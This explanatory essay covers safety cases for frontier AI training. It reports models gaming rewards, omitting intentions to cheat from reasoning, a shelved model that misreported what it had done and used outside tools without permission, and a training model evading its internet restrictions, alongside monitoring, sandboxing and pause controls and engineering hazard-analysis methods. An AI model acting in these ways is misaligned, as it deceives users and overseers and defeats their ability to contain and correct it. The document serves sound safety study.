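OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. Its central proposal is that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that its own could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. It offered the paper's guidelines as a first version and was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

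The Indian Express describes the technical safeguards for alignment, containment and monitoring. Alignment means getting a model to reliably act as its developer intends. In reinforcement learning, models often find tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and rewarding a trick teaches the model to repeat it. Developers should therefore use both AI agents and people to clean the training data, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work.

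Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. If training rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the model might learn to omit its intention to cheat, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of warning.

Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack their sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, and then close any gaps. They should run the same kind of test on every service the model could reach during training. Monitoring should run live and catch as many misaligned actions as possible. An urgent alert should call a person on duty and automatically pause the run before the model does harm. Developers should also store records of what agents did so that nobody can edit them.

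Under the operational guidelines, the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must agree before a run goes ahead, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi. Staff should also record dissents and hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone badly and work out why. The guidelines cover audits, the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model, and a complete account of residual risks. The final part covers investigating misalignment incidents and disclosing the findings.

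Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it stood, but would still not make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted more people to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff. His concern about the approvers is reasonable, because the research lead and the Chief Scientist both have a stake in the progress of research. Of the three approvers, only the Head of Safety has a job that is mainly about caution.

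As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes those later stages. A model now passes through research, where staff train and test it in sandboxes; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. It needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

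During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely fully on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees use the model, it can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Preventing harm then depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A review that cleared the model for the sandbox would therefore be weak evidence that it was safe to give to employees, which is a good reason to review it again.

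OpenAI also wrote in November that it had "introduced" safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said these requirements slowed its releases. The table compares the September guidelines with what the company had reported by then.

| Subject | Recommended in September | Reported by November |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documentation | Developers should have it before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. | OpenAI has introduced safety cases as a process. |
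| Approval | The research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist should approve a run. | A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. |
| Containment | Developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models. | Frontier training has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break out. |
| Stopping a run | Serious alerts should pause the run automatically. | A central control can stop further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. |

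The entries on containment and stopping describe working equipment. The entry on safety documentation is harder to assess, because a company can introduce a process long before it produces a convincing case. Almost all of this information also comes from OpenAI itself. In November it engaged four outside organisations to make assessments that it described as "complementing our safety cases", as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but they had not yet reported.

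It is also unclear who can block a release. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, and overseen by a committee of the board. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group only makes recommendations, which senior management, who are also responsible for the company's growth, can reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that OpenAI kept the option of changing its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That option is subject to conditions, but it allows competitive pressure to influence the criteria themselves.

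### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, the same week it published the guidelines. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying base model and train it further.

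This is the clearest example of an AI developer's pre-release check stopping a release. The new model did worse than the old one in the tests, so the company gave up the planned release. In its November post, OpenAI presents the decision as one of several cases in which it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

It was not a severe test of the gate, though, because safety and commercial interest favored the same decision. OpenAI already had a strong model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month. A model that misleads its users is also a poor product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and that performed well, but whose safety case had a gap.

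### David Robinson's resignation

Days later, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years there. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which the Atlantic published on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

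He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He thought AI companies should instead run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with redundant protections and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error could not lead to disaster. According to extracts in a later issue of thezvi, he had never, as far as he knew, had a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

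OpenAI rejected this description. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* reports that OpenAI also pointed to better security in its research environments, more work with outside evaluators and improved real-time monitoring.

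In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had defended iterative deployment. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that the existing evaluations did not cover. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Since some failures appear only in use, this is a fair argument for cautious trials, but a much weaker one for a wide release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who regrets helping to popularise iterative deployment, objects specifically to shipping systems with flaws that the company already knows about, which speeds up shipping but teaches the company little.

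Joshua Achiam, who used to lead OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct". He agreed that the professional safety engineering of other fields was not well enough established in AI, and thought that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

Robinson's account is testimony about culture and pace. Records of how many tests OpenAI cut short before each launch, or how many known problems it left open, would be more conclusive. He also left before the November post, so he could not judge how the new stage reviews work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general later made a similar accusation in a lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development before safety. No court has tested that claim yet, and the pauses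 of August and September are evidence against its strongest form.

OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August and, by its own account, spread the work across other teams, which complicates the question of who writes its safety cases. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives the arguments for and against this arrangement. Safety staff who work beside the model's builders can find problems sooner than those who arrive at the end, after others have made the important decisions. But they may then find it harder to oppose those builders when a release is at stake. Nuclear operators have the same difficulty, and they usually let people close to the plant write the case and have a separate group check it.

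### Would a company wait for a strong case?

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that companies would produce such cases if very powerful AI systems arrived within a few years. By a high-assurance case he meant an auditable argument that such a system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He thought that developers did not know how to make this argument and that learning how would probably require long delays. A company that paused alone would expect less careful competitors to overtake it, so it would probably carry on without the case. He also feared that companies would reason in biased ways about their own safety.

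Developers have since sometimes paused unilaterally. Besides the two-week pause in August, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, IT之家 reports. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Competition therefore does not rule out every voluntary delay, as Greenblatt could be read to say it does.

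His actual prediction has held up better. These delays lasted days or weeks, and companies used them to repair particular safeguards. OpenAI published its guidelines eight days after the September breach and still described a full safety case as something to aim for. Robinson's remarks support the technical half of the argument. He told the New York Times that alignment is a science problem rather than an engineering problem, and that "we don't know how" to solve it. If he is right, a longer pause would not be enough unless researchers made discoveries during it.

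Competitive pressure depends on what other companies do. OpenAI says that its halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, have proposed common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed a set capability threshold. Such standards would weaken Greenblatt's argument considerably, because a careful company would no longer fall behind by waiting. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.

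## Defining the system and finding its hazards

A company gains little by delaying a launch to finish its safety case if the list of hazards is incomplete. If the hazard log omits a hazard, nobody designs a control for it, and the argument can still look complete. The authors may miss a hazard because they defined the system too narrowly to include it, or they may define the system well and still overlook it.

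### A claim precise enough to search

Take the infusion pump's top-level claim again: "The infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use." Two engineers could accept that wording and go looking for different hazards, one studying the pump alone on a hospital ward and the other studying the pump and its glucose sensor in a patient's home. A usable claim names the system, the property claimed, the setting, the acceptable level of harm and the period for which it holds. With invented figures, a repaired version might read:

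"For two years after delivery, the pump with software version 3.2 and its own glucose sensor, used at home by trained adults, will seriously injure its users less than once in 10,000 years of use."

Ten thousand years of use could mean 10,000 patients each wearing the pump for a year. For each element of the claim, the table gives a hazard that a team could easily overlook if that element were missing.

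| Element | Repaired claim | Hazard easily overlooked without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The pump, software version 3.2 and the glucose sensor | The sensor reads too high, so the software gives too much insulin. |
| Property | No serious injury to users | The pump's materials cause an allergic reaction, although every dose is correct. |
| Setting | At home, with trained adults | A long power cut prevents the patient from recharging the pump. |
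| Acceptable harm | Less than one serious injury in 10,000 years of use | The team drops a fault as "too rare" without working out how rare it is. |
| Period | Two years after delivery | A seal hardens with age and leaks. |

The setting can change almost the whole list of hazards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so designers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. One of the three researchers also advised on an electric motor that car makers could fit in several arrangements, such as one per wheel or one on the rear axle. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car.

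The developer of a general-purpose AI model is in the same position as the motor maker, but the model has far more possible uses. Feakins and colleagues offer a template for the top-level claim, which states that a frontier AI system "does not lead to" a catastrophic impact in an operational context. The writer of a safety case fills in the system, the impact and the context. The template has no blank for the acceptable level of harm or the period the claim covers. Read literally, "does not lead to" means zero risk, which no evidence could establish. Outside reviewers have also found defects in the scope of Google DeepMind's safety case.

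Feakins and colleagues criticise some AI safety cases for considering only catastrophes. One definition of catastrophe they quote starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask when a badly specified goal, one that differs from what the developer wanted, becomes a hazard under such a definition. This threshold is reasonable in the top-level claim of a case about catastrophes, but it is a poor way to decide what goes in the hazard log, because a small failure and a large one can have the same cause.

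### Four ways to search

A group that simply lists its worries has no good way to tell when the list is complete. Structured methods give the group a fixed set of questions to ask about every part of the system.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the design piece by piece and combines each quantity, such as flow, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the tube that carries insulin, "more flow" means an overdose, and "reverse flow" means that blood could enter the tube. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for existing protection against it.

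In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out what each failure would do to the whole system. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from a hazard, such as an overdose, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an overdose requires the controller to command too much insulin and a safety cut-off to fail on the same day. If each happens independently on one day in 1,000, both happen on one day in a million. But if one faulty power supply can cause both, which engineers call a common cause failure, that figure is far too low. Fault trees are good for studying how a known hazard could arise, but analysts have to identify the hazard first.

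Nancy Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of her view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are each working as designed, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
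2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people, software and whole departments, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, work out how it could be unsafe: if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Analysts call the results unsafe control actions.
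4. Work out why each of these might happen.

### Two methods applied to one pump

One example is a simple home insulin pump with a glucose sensor, a controller, a motor, an alarm and a battery. Every few minutes the controller reads the sensor and sets how much insulin the motor delivers. The patient can also press a button for an extra dose before a meal. Insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for hours after the pump delivers it.

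An engineer doing an FMEA examines the parts one at a time. If the sensor reads too high, the patient gets too much insulin. If the battery dies, the motor stops and the patient gets no insulin and no warning. An engineer doing STPA starts from the command "give a dose" and considers when it would be unsafe, such as when an earlier dose is still working. If the patient presses the button before lunch, and the controller detects blood sugar rising during the meal and gives more, the two doses together are too large, even though the sensor, the controller and the motor all did what their designers intended.

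| Hazard | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads too high and the patient gets an overdose. | Found | Found, as a reason for an unsafe command |
| The battery dies and disables both the motor and the alarm. | Found | Easily missed, because the diagram shows commands and not wiring |
| The patient and the controller each give a dose for the same meal. | Missed, because no part has failed | Found |
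| The patient takes a dose and then lunch is an hour late. | Missed, because no part has failed | Found, as a command given too early |
| The patient is allergic to the tube. | Missed | Missed |

A careful engineer might still find some of the missed hazards, but the method would not have prompted them to look. Both methods miss the allergy because the tube has not failed and nobody has given an unsafe command. An engineer would have found it at once in a list of injuries from earlier pumps, which is a good reason to combine methods.

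### Why teams overlook hazards

Organisations often divide an analysis the way they divide the work. McDermid and colleagues mention the example of an aircraft engine bursting, which can throw out fragments that cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The engine, hydraulics and fuel teams could each produce a sound analysis of their own system and still miss this hazard, because it comes from where the systems sit relative to one another. A single person has to be responsible for checking for hazards that cross the boundaries between systems.

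Teams that focus on broken parts also miss dangerous interactions between working ones. Car makers now have a standard on the safety of the intended function, which covers systems that are unsafe even when they work as designed. For instance, an automatic braking system might correctly detect a harmless plastic bag and stop the car in fast traffic.

Teams also miss hazards when they do not consult operators, as happened with the Nimrod. The manual for a ward pump may say that a nurse responds to every alarm, but in practice there are so many false alarms that the night staff turn the volume down. Watching a shift is better than interviewing the shift manager, who may only repeat the manual.

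Copying an earlier system's hazard list saves time, and it would have caught the allergy. But the copied list repeats the earlier team's omissions and lacks any hazards that new features introduce. If the new pump adds a wireless remote control, the old list will not include the hazard of a patient accidentally controlling a neighbour's pump. It is safer to search for hazards first and then check the results against the old list.

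Using a language model to draft a hazard list creates a newer version of the same difficulty, because the model draws on lists people have already written. Mylius argues that structured methods break the work into small tasks that AI can help with, which would make large analyses practical. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes an STPA of such a tool, which found, among other hazards, that the tool could send out a report with unresolved validation errors and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

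### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

If hazard analysis were reliable, competent teams studying the same plant would reach similar results. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested this with benchmark exercises. An early exercise on an ammonia store aimed partly to measure the uncertainties and trace their origin, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. CORDIS also records that one participant planned to analyse the plant twice with the same software, once quickly with default settings and once in detail, and that a Dutch ministry would make its own quick analysis. The organisers could then separate differences between teams from differences between methods.

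In a later project, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams analysed another ammonia store (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site once, and shared the answers to their questions. To find hazards, some teams worked down from possible accidents, some worked up from deviations and failures with methods such as HAZOP, and others used checklists of possible releases.

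The seven teams selected scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but all of them identified the most important hazardous events. This is moderately reassuring about large, familiar dangers such as a burst ammonia tank, but less so about other hazards. A typical team discarded all the scenarios in the lowest category of consequences before calculating anything, so it could have discarded a hazard whose severity it had underestimated.

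The teams disagreed much more about how often each event would happen. Six of them estimated frequencies for a common set of events, with these results:

| Event | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 270 years | 25,000 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | Once in 240,000 years | Once in 170 years | 1,400 |
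| One of the pressurised tanks ruptures | Once in 2 million years | Once in 77,000 years | 26 |
| A four-inch ammonia pipe breaks | Once in 17,000 years | Once in 1,400 years | 12 |

Much of the disagreement was about scope. For a leak from the main feed pipe, one team considered 10 metres of pipe and another considered 1,000. The team with the shortest pipe still estimated the highest leak frequency, because it had separately estimated the chance of something striking the pipe, and that accounted for most of its result. Teams also made different assumptions about how many hours a year a pipe was in use.

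The six teams agreed more closely on the order of likelihood. All six ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things had to go wrong before each accident, and ranked the same rupture among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is.

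Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise on system reliability, in which each team gave an error range for its own estimates. Those ranges were considerably narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates, so a safety case that reports only one team's error range probably understates the uncertainty.

Agreement is a limited test, because seven teams can all miss the same hazard. The organisers also left detailed analysis of human and managerial factors out of the project, so we can learn little from the teams' agreement about mistakes by operators or managers. Comparing a team's list with later accidents would be a better test, but serious accidents at one plant are so rare that this could take decades.

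Software services break down more often, so the comparison is quicker. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to apply STPA to the reliability of a service. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, although the cause of an incident is easier to find afterwards. Measuring how complete the method is would also require knowing how many incidents it would have missed.

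### Estimating what two teams missed

A company can estimate how many hazards remain undiscovered by having two teams search the same system without talking to each other. If the first team finds n1 hazards, the second finds n2, and m hazards appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = (n1 × n2) / m

Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 40. If it was just as good at finding hazards that the first team missed, its 30 are half of all the hazards there are, so the total is about 60:

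N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 of an estimated 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 hazards, so about 10 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is usually too low, even when neither team copies the other, because the same hazards tend to be easy for both teams to find, which increases the overlap between their lists. Suppose the system has 80 hazards, of which 50 are obvious and 30 are obscure, and each team finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 43 entries, and about 32 entries appear on both. The formula gives a total of about 58. The teams know of 54 hazards between them and conclude that about four remain, when the true number is 26.

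AI developers' own lists show how misleading the formula's estimate can be. McDermid and colleagues list four areas of danger in an early Google DeepMind framework: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. An early OpenAI framework also had four: autonomy, cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. If biosecurity and CBRN count as a match, the lists share three areas and name five in all. The formula estimates a total of 5.3, which would mean that the two companies had found nearly everything. It is more likely that the lists overlap because the companies drew on the same research and could read each other's work.

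The second team should therefore differ from the first as much as possible in training, method and the documents it starts from. Two teams that draft their lists with the same language model are barely independent. A company can also make the estimate too high by dividing the work. If one team takes the software and the other the hardware, their lists will overlap less, however thorough the teams are.

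Someone also has to decide which entries match, since one team may write "overdose" where the other writes "motor fails to stop". If a stricter reader of the lists above accepted only 15 matches instead of 20, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80 and the number remaining from 10 to 25. The formula also gives a trivial hazard the same weight as a fatal one. It is best used to warn that a search is unfinished, because a small overlap is strong evidence of that. A large overlap is only weak evidence that the search is complete.

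### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

AI developers' published frameworks describe finding hazards through workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting. In 2025 Mylius found no systematic method in any of the frameworks.

The worked example in Feakins and colleagues begins with two hazardous events, which they chose from "many" and took from existing research on AI safety. One is that a model gives users CBRN weapons material. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims during training while pursuing different ones. They reason about the weapons risk in three steps:

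1. The capability comes from the model's training data, and there is too much of that data to remove every relevant passage.
2. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse. This training is imperfect.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. This reduces the remaining risk further.

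Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and that person may have to accept this too. The example is right to treat this side effect of a control as a separate risk.

Feakins and colleagues then build an argument in which each hazardous event needs sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They intend it as an illustration, and much of it is blank. Test results appear as "X%", the diagram leaves open which of two definitions of deceptive alignment to use, and the list of hazardous events ends in "etc". The diagram includes a place for justifying, in a real case, confidence that the list is complete. The example shows what to do with a hazard after finding one, but it does not supply this justification, which is the hardest part.

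McDermid and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, argue that the dangerous capabilities in developers' frameworks are not hazards in the engineering sense. They think nobody can assess the risk without knowing the application, because a model that could acquire computing power and run copies of itself might search for signs of cancer, draw pictures of cats or do serious damage. Their argument is less convincing for a model that anyone can use, since somebody will eventually try the harmful application. But it is a fair criticism of a hazard log that lists "autonomy" without further detail, because nobody can design a control for such a general entry.

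Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The analysis lists 18 hazards and examines a few commands in detail. In one scenario, the team that can shut the agent down sees it leaking sensitive data but hesitates, because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule the research leaders. Testing the model alone would never reveal this problem. However, Mylius assumed that the company had already listed its hazards by other means. He used STPA to help find how those hazards could arise, so any hazard missing from the list could easily stay missing. He does not claim that only STPA could have found these scenarios.

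In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary but typical AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They used STPA and two related methods. They decided against fault trees and FMEA because these concentrate on failures of individual parts, and against HAZOP because it requires a process in which every step has a clear intended function.

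One problem found with STPA was that an order to stop the agent could come too late, either because the company's procedure was slow or because the warning had sat in a queue. A comparison of published documents showed that they name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. A company may well have given someone that authority without saying so publicly.

The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is for finding dangers that build up through ordinary work. For example, over several months, staff might grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarm rules that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard.

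Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens at a real company. They expect that other analysts using the same documents would produce a different set of hazards, as happened with the ammonia teams. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an AI model that is deliberately working around its safeguards.

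### Capabilities discovered after training

Each of these methods requires some knowledge of what the system can do. A HAZOP team needs to know the intended flow before it can consider "more" or "less". An FMEA team needs to know how each part can fail, and an STPA team needs to know which commands each controller can give. A pump's designers know these things because they chose them. An AI developer knows which tools it has connected to a model, but may not know until after training whether the model can use them to break into another computer.

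The developer can still do a useful part of the analysis before training, because it already knows which accounts, files and networks the model will be able to reach. If the model will have permission to delete a customer database, the hazard log should include deletion of the database, even if nobody expects it. The simplest control is to remove the permission.

If the team leaves out a hazard because "the model cannot do this", it should record that belief in the log as an assumption, along with the test that would check it. The team then has to search for hazards again after training and whenever a new model replaces the old one. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that upgrades its coding agent overnight while its monitoring is still set up for the previous model. By morning, the hazard analysis of the old agent and any estimate of the remaining hazards would be out of date.

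Carlucci and colleagues list a mismatch between a model's abilities and its safeguards as a hazard in itself. They require the company to detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This is sensible, but STPA gives the company no way to detect an ability that nobody has thought of. The company has to rely on testing and cautious use to detect such abilities, and tests miss some failures, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks.

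## Building the argument and weighing the evidence

A team can log every hazard of the infusion pump, including the allergy, and still write a case that doesn't support its conclusion. Suppose the log correctly says that a sensor reading too high would cause an overdose. To show that this risk is under control, the author cites a certificate that the sensor's supplier follows a recognised quality standard. The certificate is genuine, but it doesn't show that the sensor reads accurately. The table gives invented examples of five faults that leave a conclusion unsupported in this way.

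| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A term changes meaning | In the claim, "overdose" means any dose above the setting, but in the test report it means more than double the setting. |
| Evidence about one thing is offered for another | The case cites attendance at a training course to show that nurses can use the pump correctly. |
| An assumption goes unstated | Every test used a fresh battery, so the results apply at home only if patients change theirs in time. |
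| Dependent evidence counts as independent | Two laboratories found the sensor accurate, but both checked it against the same faulty meter. |
| Absence of evidence counts as safety | No hospital has reported an allergic reaction, but the hospitals had no way to report one. |

Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez point out in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* that showing engineers followed a standard's process does not ensure that their evidence is sufficient for the safety claim. Writers can be tempted to use records of the process in place of evidence about the product.

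Evidence can look much stronger than it is when its sources share a cause of error. Suppose two laboratories check a sensor, and each would miss an inaccuracy one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 100. If their errors come from the same faulty meter, the second laboratory adds nothing and the chance stays at one in ten.

### Fallacies in three published safety cases

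In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. Two of the researchers read the cases separately, noted every inference they thought unsound, and then agreed on a final list. The first case was for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace, the second was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary study covering the whole of Europe's air traffic management.

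The two readers agreed on 29 faults in nine pages of diagrams from the aircraft separation case. They found 14 in two pages of diagrams from the whole-airspace study, but only two in the 22-page waste case, which both thought the most convincing.

More than half the faults in the separation case were reasons that did not bear on the claim. For example, the case claimed to have direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four reasons it gave were only that someone had specified various parts of the training. The whole-airspace study argued that the airspace would be safe if each region was safe, but did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The waste case claimed to have treated uncertainties conservatively but gave no evidence of it.

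The two reviewers of the separation case listed 15 and 18 faults, with only four in common. The lists differed partly because the case used one weak inference 15 times and the first reviewer stopped noting it after a few. Counting that inference once leaves 12 faults on the first list, four on the second and one match. The formula for estimating missed hazards then gives a total of 12 × 4 / 1 = 48 faults, of which the reviewers had found 15. This estimate is very rough because it depends on one match, but it suggests that a second reader is well worth having. Each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap.

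Greenwell and colleagues chose these cases partly because people without specialist knowledge could follow them, and both airspace cases were preliminary. We therefore can't use the counts to estimate how common such faults are in finished safety cases. We also can't conclude from them that any of the systems was unsafe, because the reviewers examined only the reasoning.

The researchers then compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight categories, for engineers with no training in logic:

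| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The argument assumes what it is meant to prove, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true. |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weakly supported claim. |
| Fallacious appeals | The author cites an irrelevant authority, comparison or common practice. |
| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses statistics, for instance by generalising from a small sample. |
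| Unsupported assertions | The author states a claim without evidence. |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some circumstances, and the author does not show that it holds in the rest. |
| Omission of key evidence | The author leaves out something the conclusion needs, such as how the components interact. |
| Linguistic fallacies | Vague or ambiguous wording leads the reader to an unjustified conclusion. |

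They drew on five general lists of fallacies and dropped the entries they thought unlikely to appear in a safety case, including emotional appeals, deliberate deception and wishful thinking. That is reasonable in a list for checking text, because authors don't write in a safety case that they merely hope a claim is true. But wishful thinking can easily lead an author to commit any of the fallacies that remain on the list.

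### Writing down why each step holds

Bloomfield and Rushby advocate a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the smaller claims at each step should guarantee the larger one. If they don't, the author has to write down what is missing as an extra claim, called a side-claim. The whole-airspace argument would need a side-claim that aircraft remain safe during handovers between regions. Writing this down lets readers ask for the evidence.

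This helps mainly by giving reviewers a definite statement to challenge. The side-claim may still be false, and a well-formed argument can still be circular or use a word in two senses.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what the author wants to conclude. "The pump cut off delivery in all 200 simulated faults" is a measured claim. "The pump will cut off delivery when a patient's life depends on it" is a useful claim. The author needs a reason to move from the first to the second, such as an analysis showing that the simulated faults cover the ways the pump can fail.

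Before running the test, the author should also say what result would count against the claim. If no plausible result would, the test is a poor one. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that the cut-off works, and a working cut-off passes the test 99% of the time. If the test is so mild that a defective cut-off would pass 90% of the time, a pass should raise the engineer's confidence to only about 81.5%:

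(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.815

With a harder test that a defective cut-off passes only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives about 98.8%. After either test the engineer could truthfully write "the pump passed and we are more than 80% confident", but the engineer already had most of that confidence before the mild test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend judging evidence by how much it changes the prior belief, and asking whether the evidence would fit the opposite claim equally well.

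A second piece of evidence adds the most when it could easily have contradicted the first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI developer that watches for new kinds of cyberattack by scanning chat groups on the dark web and collecting reports from companies' security teams. The reports are much more useful if they tend to catch attacks that the scanning misses.

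Authors should also record each defeater and what they did about it. An entry for the pump might read: "The 200 tests used older software. We repeated them on version 3.2, and the pump passed them all." Under Assurance 2.0, the claim affected by a defeater counts as unsupported until someone resolves the defeater, and so does every claim above it, up to the top-level claim. To finish the case, authors must either resolve the defeater or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep resolved defeaters in the file so that later engineers and reviewers can see whether someone has already considered their doubts.

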